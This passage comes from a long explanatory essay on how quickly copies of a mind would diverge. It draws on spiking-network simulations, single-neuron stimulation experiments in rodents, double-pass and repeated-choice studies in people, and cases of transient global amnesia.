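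The shared signal mainly changed how similar the copies remained after they stopped diverging. When runs from different saved states received the same signal, their voltage correlations varied between about 0.1 and 0.4, higher than without a signal. The correlation between the two copies quickly fell to this level. After that, the copies responded to the whisker movements no more similarly than runs from different saved states did, so their remaining similarity came from the shared signal rather than the shared saved state.

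Some neurons fired at almost exactly the same times in each run while the signal lasted. The thalamus was only partly responsible, since its fibres made up just 7% of the connections onto neurons in layer 4 and even less in the layers below. When the researchers kept each neuron's usual thalamic spikes but replaced the rest of its input with spikes recorded when there was no signal, most neurons lost their precise timing. The feedback that amplifies noise can therefore also spread a precise response through the circuit.

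Nolte and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit on how reliably the cortex responds to the senses. In an emulation of a whole brain, the thalamus would also have noisy synapses, so two copies looking at the same virtual scene would have somewhat different signals reaching the cortex, unless their random numbers also matched.

### From a small circuit to larger networks

A human brain has nearly three million times as many neurons as this circuit, so the result might depend on size. The researchers tested this by joining seven such circuits into one of about 220,000 neurons. The central circuit diverged only slightly faster than it had alone, and only neurons near its edge, which received extra synapses from the surrounding circuits, were affected. This agrees with Clark's finding that growth rates hardly depend on the size of a random network, although 220,000 neurons is a tiny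 fraction of the number in a brain.

Izhikevich and Edelman (2008), in *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, had already tested the effect of a single spike in a much larger but less detailed model. It had a million neurons and almost half a billion synapses, and its long-distance connections were based on a scan of a human brain. At first, activity died out within seconds without random releases at the synapses. The researchers kept these releases on for 30 minutes of simulated time while a learning rule adjusted the synapses. The network could then stay active by itself, and the researchers ran it for another 30 minutes without the random releases before using its state as the starting point for their tests.

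The researchers ran the model twice from the same saved state, adding one spike the second time. The extra spike caused other neurons to gain or lose spikes, until the activity of every neuron had changed. After 400 milliseconds, the total electrical activity of the cortex differed from the undisturbed run by one standard deviation on average. Removing a spike had the same effect, and neither the neuron's type nor its location made a significant difference. A weaker disturbance, in which one neuron received a single extra excitatory signal, often had no effect, and when it did, it took longer to spread.

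This 400 milliseconds is not comparable with Nolte and colleagues' figure for the rat circuit. It is the time one spike took to produce a large difference in Izhikevich and Edelman's model. The rat circuit figure is the time until no similarity remained, with noise acting on every neuron at once.

Izhikevich and Edelman also used a much coarser measure than the voltage of a single neuron. They added up electrical activity from across the cortex, so the extra spike had altered the timing of large-scale brain waves as well as of individual spikes. Population activity also diverged quickly in the rat circuit when there was no sensory input. Without a shared signal, two copies may therefore differ in their overall activity from moment to moment, even if their long-term averages are the same.

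Izhikevich and Edelman found that divergence was faster in larger networks, but they did not study this in detail. Their simulated neurons had only about 500 synapses each, far fewer than real ones. In *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues (2024) point out that such reductions probably alter a network's activity. Their model covers one square millimetre from each of 34 areas in one half of the human cortex, with 3.47 million neurons and 42.8 billion synapses, or about 12,000 synapses per neuron.

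The researchers also disturbed a single spike. The disturbance spread through the network almost as fast as the signal delays allowed, according to *Spiking neural networks reach a new level*, an article from EBRAINS, the European research platform that hosts such models. The model's assumed signal speed between areas is 3.5 metres per second, so a signal would travel 10 centimetres in about 29 milliseconds. The distance between brain areas would therefore delay microscopic divergence by only a few hundredths of a second.

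### When different spikes carry the same information

Izhikevich and Edelman thought their result could mean either that individual spikes are so changeable that only statistical patterns matter, or that every spike helps to determine the state of the brain and so the details of behaviour. Their model cannot show which is right because it has no behaviour. The rat circuit has none either, and Nolte and colleagues followed it for only about a second at a time, with no lasting changes in its synapses. The synapses in Izhikevich and Edelman's model could learn, but their test compared the electrical activity of the two runs rather than what each had learned.

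Networks built to perform a task give some support to the first interpretation. Boerlin and Denève (2011), in *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory*, simulated a small network that estimates the position of a moving object and stores it after the object disappears. A neuron fires only if its spike would bring the network's estimate closer to what the evidence supports. If a neuron misses a spike, the error remains until a neighbour with a similar role corrects it, and if a neuron fires an extra spike, its neighbours adjust in the opposite direction.

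When Boerlin and Denève added one spike, the times of all later spikes changed. But the average firing rate returned to normal within 10 milliseconds, and the network's estimate of the mouse's position remained accurate. Two copies of this network could therefore have entirely different spike patterns and still give the same estimate.

The correction was less complete when noise continued. At the highest noise level, the network's estimate after half a second of input was about 15% less precise than the best possible one. The estimate became worse while the network had to rely on memory, because errors accumulated with no new evidence to correct them. Two noisy copies might agree while they watched the mouse but differ slightly about its position several seconds after it disappeared.

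Moreno-Bote and Drugowitsch (2015), in *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network*, found similar stability in a network that works out the causes of a mixed signal, as when someone picks out the smell of coffee in a café. Weak noise shifted the spike times noticeably but had practically no effect on accuracy. Noise 30 times stronger made the spike patterns very different, yet the network's errors increased only modestly. This was possible because the network had many more neurons than it needed to describe its input, which let many combinations of active neurons represent the same smell.

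The neurons' spikes still had to be coordinated within each run. Moreno-Bote and Drugowitsch built artificial responses by combining the activity of different neurons from different runs. The errors became much larger, even though each neuron's activity was genuine. If two copies of a mind worked this way, each would have its own coordinated pattern of spikes, and a neuron's activity in one copy could not simply replace that of its counterpart in the other.

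These networks show that behaviour could remain the same after spiking has diverged, but not that the cortex works this way. Their designers chose the connections so that the networks would correct errors, and gave them tasks in which the evidence determines a right answer. A finely balanced choice, such as one between two equally attractive jobs, has no right answer for error correction to restore.

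### Reproducibility in newer simulations

Cortical simulations have become much larger and faster since the restart experiment. In November 2025, the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, run on the Fugaku supercomputer (UEC, 2025). Nobody appears to have repeated the save-and-restart test at this scale.

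Researchers usually check whether large simulations are reproducible by comparing spike statistics rather than individual spikes. Their standard test case is a 2014 model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of brain surface, with about 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, describe how the model became a benchmark for new hardware. The fastest hardware runs it 20 times faster than real time. A machine passes if its spike statistics are compatible with those of a reference simulation.

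An early comparison, *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, ran the model on two systems that store numbers in different formats and used different random seeds. The two systems produced very similar spike statistics. In October 2026, *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* applied the same kind of test to 15 minutes of simulated activity on a new type of chip, comparing how often neurons fired, how irregular their spikes were and how strongly pairs of neurons were correlated.

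*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) used the same three measures to check simulations of a model covering several areas of the cortex. It notes that the model's activity varies a great deal between random seeds even when the software is unchanged, so it compares a full minute of activity.

These tests are much less strict than a comparison of two copies. The programs draw the connections at random from the same probabilities, so two simulations can pass even though their neurons are wired differently. Senk and colleagues cite a further weakness, which is that the correlations in the 2014 model remained the same when researchers replaced each synapse's strength with the average for its type. A simulated brain could therefore pass after losing the individual synaptic strengths that stored much of what it had learned.

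## Experiments on living brains: added spikes and repeated stimuli

Researchers can run a simulated circuit twice from the same state, but they cannot do this with a living brain. An experimenter who adds a spike to a rat's cortex cannot observe what the same brain would have done without it, so tests for divergence must be indirect. Some experimenters cause the same small disturbance many times and compare the average activity with and without it. Others repeat a stimulus and measure how much the responses vary.

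In both designs, every trial starts from a slightly different brain state, whereas two copies would start from exactly the same one. Averaging across trials also hides part of the effect. Suppose an extra spike makes a distant neuron fire once more than it otherwise would on half of the trials and once less on the other half, depending on what the rest of the network is doing. The spike changes the neuron's activity every time, but the average stays the same. In a chaotic network, most later effects of a disturbance should cancel out in this way, so an averaged recording can look normal even though the disturbance changed the activity on every trial.

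### One extra spike in a rat's cortex

In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (2010), London, Roth and colleagues estimated how strongly a living cortex amplifies a single spike. They recorded the voltage inside neurons of anaesthetised rats, in the barrel cortex, which receives signals from the whiskers. They found that one extra spike in a neuron leads to about 28 additional spikes in the neurons it connects to. No single target has to respond strongly. If the neuron had 2,800 targets, each would need only a 1% chance of firing an extra spike.

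If each of the 28 spikes had the same effect as the first, there would be 784 extra spikes after the second step and about 22,000 after the third. The balance between excitation and inhibition in the cortex prevents this runaway growth in activity. But missing spikes also count as differences between two runs, so the number of changed spikes can keep growing even if the total number of spikes hardly changes.

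If the number of changed spikes multiplies by 28 at every step, the growth law gives a Lyapunov time equal to the length of a step divided by ln 28 (about 3.3). If a step takes 10 milliseconds, for illustration, the Lyapunov time is about 3 milliseconds. After eight steps, or 80 milliseconds, one changed spike would have led to more changed spikes than the brain has neurons. The real spread must be slower, because many of these spikes would reach the same neurons and signals take time to cross the brain. Even if it were ten times slower, it would take less than a second.

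London and colleagues used the amplification to work out how noisy the cortex must be. Small accidents, such as a synapse failing to transmit, happen in a brain all the time. If the network amplifies each of them, the exact spikes that reach a neuron depend partly on past accidents unrelated to what the animal is seeing or feeling. The neuron adds up thousands of these inputs, so its voltage fluctuates even when the stimulus is the same. According to their theoretical analysis, these fluctuations are roughly 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts and carry no information.

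With this much noise, a brain that relied on the exact timing of individual spikes would make constant errors. London and colleagues suggested that the brain could avoid them by using either firing rates, which average out the noise, or large, fast voltage jumps that stand out from it. They found very few such jumps in their recordings, so they concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates. If so, divergence in spike times alone would matter little.

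### How many neighbours one neuron affects

Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, studied how stimulating a single neuron affects its neighbours in awake mice. They gave neurons in the visual cortex one protein that makes a cell fire under laser light and another that glows when the cell is active. They aimed a laser at one neuron for 100 milliseconds, which typically added one to seven spikes, and filmed 100 to 300 of its neighbours. They repeated this 100 to 150 times for each target while the mice rested with nothing to look at.

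The results cover 54 target neurons in 6 mice. Within 132 milliseconds of the laser switching on, about 15% of the recorded neighbours fired more than before and fewer than 1% fired less. The microscope captured only about a twentieth of the neurons in the area, so the researchers estimated that each target raised the activity of more than 450 neighbours. Doubling the number of added spikes increased the neighbours' response by only about a fifth, and the effect had no obvious minimum number of spikes needed for it to spread.

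Most of the affected neurons probably had no direct connection to the target. Neurons of this type connect to only about 5 to 8% of their close neighbours, so fewer than 16 out of 200 would have received the target's spikes directly. The rest must have responded to changes in other neurons.

Earlier studies found much smaller effects, or effects in the opposite direction. In *The Effect of Single Pyramidal Neuron Firing Within Layer 2/3* (2018), Meyer, Golshani and Smirnakis used an electrode to make one neuron in a mouse's visual cortex fire 12 to 15 spikes at a time. Fewer than 0.75% of the neurons within about 200 micrometres responded reliably, whether the mouse was awake or lightly anaesthetised. In 2012, Kwan and Dan found that about 2% of neighbours responded in anaesthetised mice. Among inhibitory neurons, the share in Kwan and Dan's experiment was about 30%, according to *How many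 neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* (Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues, 2020).

In *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1*, Chettih and Harvey (2019) used light to add about six spikes to single neurons in awake mice that were watching moving stripes. The main effect on other neurons was suppression, and activity across the population fell by about 0.5%. Neighbours closer than 70 micrometres fired slightly more on average, while those about 110 micrometres away were suppressed most. The researchers also aimed the light at places with no light-sensitive neuron, to rule out effects of the light itself.

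Knauer and Stüttgen's *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks* (2019) also reports a slight overall decrease in firing, in anaesthetised rats. Of 630 recorded units, 50 changed their firing rate during stimulation, compared with the 31 or 32 expected by chance. Thirty of the 50 fired less.

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Meyer and colleagues looked for neurons that responded on a large share of trials. Their method detected only about half of the neurons that fired an extra spike 40% of the time, and it would have missed one that responded once in every ten trials. They did find a small rise in the summed activity of all the neighbours, which suggests that many neurons responded too weakly to be detected individually. Chettih and Harvey would have needed about 2,500 repeats to measure the effect clearly for a single pair of neurons,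 so they averaged over more than 150,000 pairs instead.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried 193 targets and kept those that the laser made fire often enough, so their 15% applies only to successful stimulation. They also point out that they probably missed many decreases in firing, because a neuron that hardly ever fires cannot fire much less.

The state of the cortex may matter too. Chettih and Harvey's mice were watching a visual stimulus, while Ribeiro's were not. *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex* lists this among several differences that make such experiments hard to compare. Another is the number of neurons stimulated, since adding spikes to one neuron may have a very different effect from activating ten. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* starts from the hypothesis that the same circuit can strengthen or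 suppress a pattern, depending on its input.

All of these experiments found that a few spikes in one neuron detectably alter the activity around it. Either an increase or a decrease in the neighbours' firing makes two copies differ.

### What happens after the response fades

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether the neighbours' activity revealed where a disturbance had started. They stimulated up to ten neurons in random order and trained a program to identify the target from the activity of the other neurons. It was right about 60% of the time, compared with 10 to 25% for guessing. In some experiments, its accuracy fell to chance only after the researchers removed 70% of the most informative neurons. Its accuracy also dropped quickly once the laser was off.

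This might mean that the disturbance died out, in which case two copies would become similar again. Or the disturbance might have spread and mixed with the rest of the brain's activity until it no longer looked alike from one trial to the next, in which case the copies would keep diverging. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities without an undisturbed run for comparison. Nolte and colleagues had such a run for their simulated circuit, where one extra spike led to lasting divergence.

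Ribeiro and colleagues think the response is so widespread because the cortex operates near a critical point, at which each spike leads to about one more on average. Well below this point, disturbances fade quickly, and above it, activity can sustain itself without input. Close to it, a single spike can set off a cascade of almost any size. Their simulation of 90,000 neurons matched the mouse data best near the critical point.

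An average of one further spike seems to conflict with London and colleagues' figure of 28, but the two could be compatible if inhibition prevents nearly as many spikes as excitation adds. The simulation cannot be used to test this because it has no inhibitory neurons. It is also much more sensitive to its exact settings than the real cortex appears to be.

### From one neuron to behaviour

In 2008, Houweling and Brecht tested whether a rat could notice activity in just one of its neurons. *What a single neuron contributes to perception and behaviour* describes how the rats first learned to lick when a weak current excited part of the barrel cortex. The researchers then compared trials in which an electrode made a single neuron fire with trials without stimulation. Knauer and Stüttgen report that about 14 spikes in one neuron produced a detectable response in about 5% of trials. The effect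 was weak for neurons that were probably excitatory, and stronger but more variable for those probably inhibitory.

Whether the rats responded also depended on the pattern of the spikes. Bernardi, Doron and colleagues (2021), in *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector*, report that in later experiments, stimulating a neuron for longer made little difference, but an irregular current made the rats much more likely to respond. Their model reproduces this if the rest of the brain reacts to changes in the cortex's activity rather than to its total. Borst and Houweling (2018), in *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, found that strong firing in one highly sensitive neuron can improve the detection of a real touch.

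Rats and mice don't reliably notice this little activity. Dalgleish and colleagues trained mice to lick when light activated a chosen group of neurons in the barrel cortex. The mice needed about 14 active neurons to detect the stimulation, and detection stopped improving at about 37. The surrounding network responded with matching suppression, which kept overall activity in balance. If the visual cortex is similar, the hundreds of neighbours affected by Ribeiro and colleagues' stimulation could change their firing without the mouse noticing.

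These tests do not measure how often two copies would act differently. Training gives the added spikes a meaning that an accidental spike would not have, so the 5% probably overstates how often a single neuron has a direct effect on behaviour. But the tests miss indirect effects. Suppose an extra spike changed the rat's decision on one trial in ten, causing a lick half the time and preventing one the other half. The total number of licks would stay the same, so the experiment would show no effect, even though two copies would have acted differently on a tenth of the trials.

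### Reliable neurons in a variable brain

A neuron in a living brain rarely responds to the same stimulus in exactly the same way twice, but little of this variation comes from the neuron's own firing mechanism. In 1995, Mainen and Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same fluctuating current into neurons in slices of rat cortex. The neurons spiked at the same times on each repeat, to within about a millisecond. When the current was constant, the spike times were much less consistent. *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns* (2021) cites the reliability of single neurons as evidence that variation in a living brain mostly reflects activity in the surrounding network.

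Unreliable synapses add further variation to a neuron's input before it reaches the firing mechanism. In a detailed model of a neuron from the hippocampus, which is important for memory, *The Effect of Neural Noise on Spike Time Precision* (2012) found that the random release of neurotransmitter limited the precision of spike times to about 2.5 milliseconds on average. Random ion channels alone produced errors of at most 0.15 milliseconds. This agrees with Nolte and colleagues' finding that synapses were the main source of divergence in their circuit.

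Carandini (2004), in *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex*, showed how modest differences in voltage can become large differences in firing. He repeatedly presented moving stripes to cats and recorded the voltage inside neurons in the visual cortex. After he removed the spikes and smoothed the recordings, the voltage typically varied between repeats by about 3.3 millivolts. In one neuron, the variance of the voltage grew less than fourfold from the weakest to the strongest responses, while the variance of the firing rate grew almost a hundredfold.

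This happens because the average voltage often lies close to the firing threshold, as in a balanced network. If the average is 2 millivolts below the threshold, the neuron fires on a repeat where the voltage is 3.3 millivolts above average, but not on one where it is 3.3 millivolts below. In Carandini's model, the voltage varied by the same amount at every stimulus strength, and a fixed rule turned it into a firing rate. The model reproduced most of the variation in firing without any noise in spike production.

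Carandini called this voltage variation of 3.3 millivolts low, although it lies in the middle of the range that London and colleagues called high, 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts. Variation of this size is low compared with the variation in firing rates, but high for a brain that would have to rely on precise spike times. The figures agree only roughly, because the experiments used different species and brain areas. Carandini's figure also includes every cause of variation, whereas London and colleagues' covers only the noise that the network generates.

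### When variation is not noise

Some of the variation between repeats would not separate two copies. If a mouse is drowsy on one trial and alert on the next, its neurons respond differently, and a researcher who does not know about the drowsiness would count the difference as noise. Two copies that started from the drowsy state would both be drowsy. The same goes for hunger, attention or a memory of the previous trial.

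Carandini notes that other researchers had linked variable responses in the visual cortex with spontaneous changes in the state of the cortex. Similarly, Ribeiro and colleagues found that if the network was already very active before the laser came on, its activity afterwards closely followed the earlier level.

Even variation that looks random may have a definite cause. In Boerlin and Denève's simulated network, each neuron fired according to a fixed rule, yet its spikes had nearly the same statistics as random ones, even with no noise from outside. An observer with a complete record of the network's state could have predicted every spike.

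Repeated stimuli are therefore a poor way to measure how quickly copies diverge. Two trials in the same animal are more like two simulations started from different saved states. Comparing them shows how much two runs of the same brain can differ under the same stimulus, which is roughly how much copies would differ once their shared starting point no longer mattered.

In 2010, Churchland and colleagues analysed recordings from seven areas of the cortex in monkeys and cats, and found that neurons' responses became less variable when a stimulus appeared. Knauer and Stüttgen cite an experiment in which macaque neurons responded much more consistently to changing images than to still ones, which resembles Mainen and Sejnowski's result with fluctuating current. A shared stimulus should therefore keep the activity of two copies more alike, as the whisker signal did in the simulated circuit. In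 Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment, stimulating a single neuron did not have this effect on its neighbours, perhaps because the disturbance was too small.

### The dispute over human brain waves

Researchers disagree about whether human scalp recordings, or electroencephalograms (EEGs), show chaos, because chaos and noise are hard to tell apart. According to AI Impacts, some studies of normal brain activity found signs of chaos, but others showed that certain kinds of noise can produce the same signs. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of millions of neurons. Any chaos in this activity would depend on so many variables that researchers could not easily reconstruct its dynamics from a recording, and apparent noise may itself come from chaos that nobody has been able to identify. During seizures, the activity becomes simple enough for researchers to detect its chaotic pattern.

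The answer matters for whether a single hardware error would make copies that draw the same random numbers diverge. An EEG recording alone isn't enough to settle this, because it shows only the path one brain took, not the path it would have taken from a slightly different start.

The strongest evidence from living tissue is the amplification that London and colleagues measured. Together with the restarted simulations, it makes it likely that two copies would diverge microscopically within a second once anything differed between them, although no experiment on a living brain has timed the process directly. The evidence for behavioural divergence is much weaker, because a rat's lick is a very simple action and a burst of spikes in one neuron usually did not change it. Experiments that follow each disturbance for less than a second or so cannot detect dispositional divergence. Researchers can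 learn more about choices by asking the same person the same question twice.

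## People given the same situation twice

Researchers often ask one person the same question twice. The person's brain changes in detail between the two occasions, much as the brains of two copies would come to differ in detail soon after duplication. How often the answers differ is therefore a rough guide to how often copies, which nobody can test directly, would behave differently in the same situation.

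### The double-pass method

In a typical experiment, a participant looks at two patches of random visual noise, like the snow on an untuned television, and has to say which one also contains a faint signal, such as a bar. The experimenter saves the exact noise patterns and later shows the whole series again, usually in a different order. Researchers then calculate the share of correct answers and the share of trials on which the participant gave the same answer both times. *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* describes these two measures and extends this "double-pass" method to recognising words.

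The images are identical on both passes, so any change of answer must come from the participant, as *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* explains. Researchers call the source of these changes internal noise, which includes unreliable synapses, blinks and slips of the finger. People typically give the same answer both times on about three trials out of four, compared with one out of two if they pressed buttons at random.

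To turn this rate into an amount of noise, researchers use a simple model, which *Forgetting in visual working memory* sets out. The participant's response to a stimulus is the sum of two parts:

r = r_e + r_i

The first part, r_e, comes from the noise in the image and is the same on both passes. The second, r_i, is the internal noise, which takes a new random value each time. Let k be the typical size of the internal part divided by that of the external part. If the images contain no signal at all, so that the participant is only ever responding to noise, the model gives

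agreement = 1/2 + (1/π) · arcsin(1/(1 + k²))

With no internal noise, k is 0 and the answers always match. Agreement falls to 73% at k = 0.7 and 62% at k = 1.3. A real signal raises these figures because it pushes both answers towards the same side.

In 1988, Burgess and Colborne used the method with a simple visual task. According to Lu and Dosher (1999), they needed internal noise of about 0.6 to 0.8 times the external noise to explain their data. A 2010 review of 20 projects, with 40 participants and more than 400 separate estimates, found a higher average ratio of about 1.3. The results are compatible because the review covered a much wider range of tasks. It found a ratio of 0.8 to 0.9 for simple images like those of Burgess and Colborne, but averages of 1.7 for sounds and 1.9 for images that participants had to see in three dimensions. At a ratio of 1.3, internal noise causes about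 63% of the variation in a person's responses, and the images cause the rest.

### The chance of ten matching answers

Suppose two copies of a participant, drawing separate random numbers, each judge the same ten pairs of images, and that they agree as often as one person does across two passes. With an agreement rate of 75%, the chance that all ten answers match is

0.75^10 ≈ 0.056

or about one in eighteen. The copies would first disagree on the fourth question on average. At one question every three seconds, that is about 12 seconds into the test.

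This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that a match on one question makes a match on the next neither more nor less likely. Internal noise probably breaks this assumption. In *Dynamic properties of internal noise probed by modulating binocular rivalry*, researchers showed each eye a different image, which makes people see the two images alternately. They repeated the same sequence of image changes and inferred that internal noise has a 1/f spectrum, meaning that its slow drifts are larger than its fast fluctuations. Matches would then come in clusters. If the copies agreed 90% of the time in half of all runs and 60% of the time in the other half, the average would still be 75%, but the chance of ten matches would rise to about 18%.

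Because of slow drifts, a person's second pass may also be a poor stand-in for a second copy. Two new copies of a participant would start equally tired, like the two copies of the drowsy mouse, so at first they would probably agree at a rate somewhat above the double-pass figure. Any extra agreement that came from fast-changing brain states would be brief. *Alpha-band phase* links internal noise to the phase of a brain rhythm of roughly 10 cycles per second, and in Izhikevich and Edelman's simulation a single extra spike altered the timing of large-scale brain waves within half a second.

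Copies might also disagree about something they had both seen clearly. *Forgetting in visual working memory* used the double-pass method to study memory for visual features, and attributed the fading of these memories to internal noise. If this is right, two copies that saw the same colour and held it in mind would slowly come to remember slightly different colours.

The disagreement rate of one in four applies to deliberately difficult questions. Experimenters usually make the signal so faint that participants are right only about three times out of four. The same two copies would easily agree on a simple question, such as whether a bright light was on.

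### The same gambles again

Economists have run similar tests with choices based on preference rather than perception. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked 80 students to choose between pairs of gambles. Each gamble paid one of four equally likely amounts, in tokens worth five cents each. One difficult choice was between a gamble paying 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens and another paying 16, 16, 94 or 94. The second pays more on average, but the first has a better worst case. An easy choice was between a gamble paying 12, 14, 16 or 96 tokens and a guaranteed 85.

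The students answered each question three times, with other questions in between, and nobody told them that questions would repeat. On each of the four difficult questions, between 39% and 51% of students changed their answer at least once. On the easy ones, between 0% and 3% did. Nine out of ten students changed at least one answer during the experiment.

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, showing 103 people each of 37 pairs of gambles four times. Participants gave the same answer all four times in 81% of cases. They were inconsistent on about 50% of the difficult pairs from the earlier experiment, 1.5% of the easy ones and 16% of the 30 new pairs, most of which were of intermediate difficulty.

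Two copies would each give one answer, so the matching comparison is between pairs of a person's four answers. If the four answers split three to one, half of the possible pairs differ, and if they split two to two, two thirds do. By this count, two answers from the same person to the same question differed about 10% of the time in Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' totals. Two copies that differed at that rate would have roughly a one in three chance of agreeing on ten choices in a row.

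The average combines very different rates. Two answers must have differed between 25% and 34% of the time on the difficult pairs, which is close to the rate for faint signals in noise, but less than 1% of the time on the easy pairs. If the choices are independent, copies would have at most about a 5% chance of matching on all ten of ten difficult pairs, and a more than 90% chance on ten easy pairs.

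### Whether people change their answers on purpose

Some of these reversals may have been deliberate rather than random. Agranov and Ortoleva also asked the same question three times in a row, and told the students beforehand that they would. 71% still gave different answers to at least one question, and most of them said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, often to spread their risk. When the researchers offered to let a coin flip decide for a small fee, 29% of students paid for it at least once.

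Alós-Ferrer and colleagues doubt that a wish to mix the options explains reversals when the repetitions are far apart. They let participants choose a mixture directly, for example a three in four chance of receiving the first gamble and a one in four chance of the second. If people had been varying their answers to produce such a mixture, their earlier choices should have split in the same proportions. When participants asked for a mixture, the proportions matched only 15% of the time. The researchers think most reversals come from noise in how the brain values each option.

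A person's reason for reversing a choice affects whether copies of that person would disagree. A student who picks the safe gamble on Monday may pick the risky one on Tuesday for variety. Two copies made on Tuesday morning would both remember Monday's choice, and both might switch. But if the student chooses on a whim, the copies could easily choose differently. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found in *Stable Randomization* that some people mix their answers across many kinds of task, including tasks where one option is plainly better. Two copies of such a person would both tend to mix their answers, but might choose differently on any given occasion.

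### Close calls and settled preferences

The drift-diffusion model, which Agranov and Ortoleva describe, shows how noise could decide one choice and leave another untouched. A person choosing between options p and q adds up evidence in small steps:

X(t) = X(t−1) + v + ε(t)

Here X is the evidence so far, which starts at zero. The drift v is proportional to how much more the person values p than q, and ε is random noise with a typical size of 1. The person chooses p when X rises to a threshold b, and q when it falls to −b. If the steps are small compared with b, the probability of choosing p is approximately

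P = 1/(1 + exp(−2vb))

Two copies with independent noise disagree when one chooses p and the other q, which happens with probability 2P(1 − P). In the following three examples, b is 10 and the noise is equally strong. If the person values both options equally, the drift v is zero and the copies disagree half of the time. A drift of 0.05 makes P about 73% and the disagreement rate 39%. With a drift of 0.3, P is 99.8% and the copies disagree about once in 200 choices.

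Researchers disagree about whether reversals depend on the difference in value. Agranov and Ortoleva found that it predicted reversals poorly once they accounted for whether a question was difficult, and they regard this as evidence against the model. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that the two factors can't be separated in those data, because the options in a difficult pair differed in average payoff by at most 7.25 tokens and those in an easy pair by at least 15. When they added pairs with intermediate differences, people became steadily more consistent as the difference in value grew. Both groups agree that reversals are rare when one option is clearly better, which is the most important result for copies.

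An overall agreement rate can therefore be misleading. Two passes through a test would agree about 75% of the time if every question leaned 85% towards one answer, or if half the questions had certain answers and the other half were coin tosses. In the second case, copies would never differ on the questions with certain answers.

Daily life contains both close calls and easy choices. If copies disagree on 30% of close calls, they are more likely than not to differ at least once in the first two. People may make several close calls a minute, such as whether to say "fine" or "no problem", in which case the first visible difference between copies might come within a minute. If copies disagreed only at the rate for easy gambles, they would need to make at least 70 choices before a difference became more likely than not. Copies of someone who has never liked gambling might both turn down a bet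 every day for years, as long as their values stayed the same. Long-term studies of personality are a better guide to whether their values would stay the same.

### Transient global amnesia

Transient global amnesia, a rare disorder in which a person suddenly stops forming new memories, provides a less controlled version of the same experiment. Attacks last six hours on average, according to MSD Manuals' *Transient Global Amnesia*. Patients can still talk, pay attention and behave normally with other people, but they often don't know where they are or what the date is, and may ask repeatedly.

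Radiolab's *Loops* (2011) includes recordings of Mary Sue Campbell, a Californian who fell ill in August 2010. Her family filmed her in hospital with her daughter Christine. Their conversation restarted about every 90 seconds. Each time, Campbell asked the date, realised that her birthday had passed, said "Darn", asked what had happened, looked astonished when Christine mentioned the paramedics and said it was creepy. In one clip, this had been going on for two and a half hours, and a nurse could mouth the words along with her.

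Her doctor, Jonathan Vlahos, had seen about six such patients and said that they all repeated themselves down to the phrasing. He compared the brain to a machine that always gives the same output for the same inputs. In the recordings, the topics, their order and Campbell's emotional reactions hardly change, but her wording does. In one round, she asks whether her birthday has "already passed", and in another she says it is "already after my birthday". "Darn" becomes "Oh, darn", and "This is creepy!" becomes "It's so creepy."

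Other accounts describe similar repetition. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that a woman whose home was being renovated kept asking her husband why there were boxes everywhere and why the laundry was on the bed. In *A Blank-Slate Brain*, a 2026 collection of patients' stories from Katie Couric Media, another woman kept asking where her dog was. Each time her husband told her that it had died, she cried as if for the first time.

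These cases suggest that a similar state of mind in a similar setting leads to similar behaviour, even when the neurons' spikes differ. Ninety seconds is more than 200 times as long as Nolte and colleagues' simulated circuits took to diverge completely, so the details of Campbell's brain activity had almost certainly changed by the start of each round. Yet her side of the conversation stayed nearly the same. Two copies might also say much the same things for a while after their spikes had diverged completely.

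But the evidence is weak. The illness stops new memories from forming, but it doesn't return the brain to an earlier state. Patients become tired, their moods change and they gradually recover. Campbell's rounds grew from 90 seconds to several minutes as her memory came back. Much of the repetition also comes from the setting, because boxes in the room prompt questions about boxes, and Christine's answers were nearly as repetitive as her mother's questions. Vlahos said all his patients struggled with where and when they were. If different people ask the same questions in that situation, we can learn little from the repetition about how closely a particular mind would match its copy. The reports are also anecdotes, and families are more likely to film and retell a striking repetition than an ordinary confused conversation. No one seems to have counted how often patients use the same words.

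### How one different choice leads to others

At one point, instead of giving her usual answers, Christine told her mother that they had been having the same conversation for two and a half hours. Campbell's replies changed at once. She said "Get out of here", asked whether it had really been the same thing every time, and then asked what day of the week it was. The old pattern returned because she could not remember Christine's remark.

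Copies with working memories would not return to the old pattern so easily. Suppose one copy of the translator agrees to deliver the contract by Friday and the other offers to ring back. The client thanks the first copy and ends the call, but asks the second what the problem is. Until then, the copies had heard the same words and differed only because of noise. Now they hear different words, think about different things and remember different conversations. In x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), the input I now differs between them because it depends on what each has just done.

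The next choices can then differ even where the copies' preferences are settled. Both copies might always be honest with clients, but the client asks only one of them what the problem is. That copy mentions another deadline, the client offers the job to somebody else, and by the evening one copy is translating while the other is looking for work. Each difference in behaviour puts the copies in different situations, which lead to more differences.

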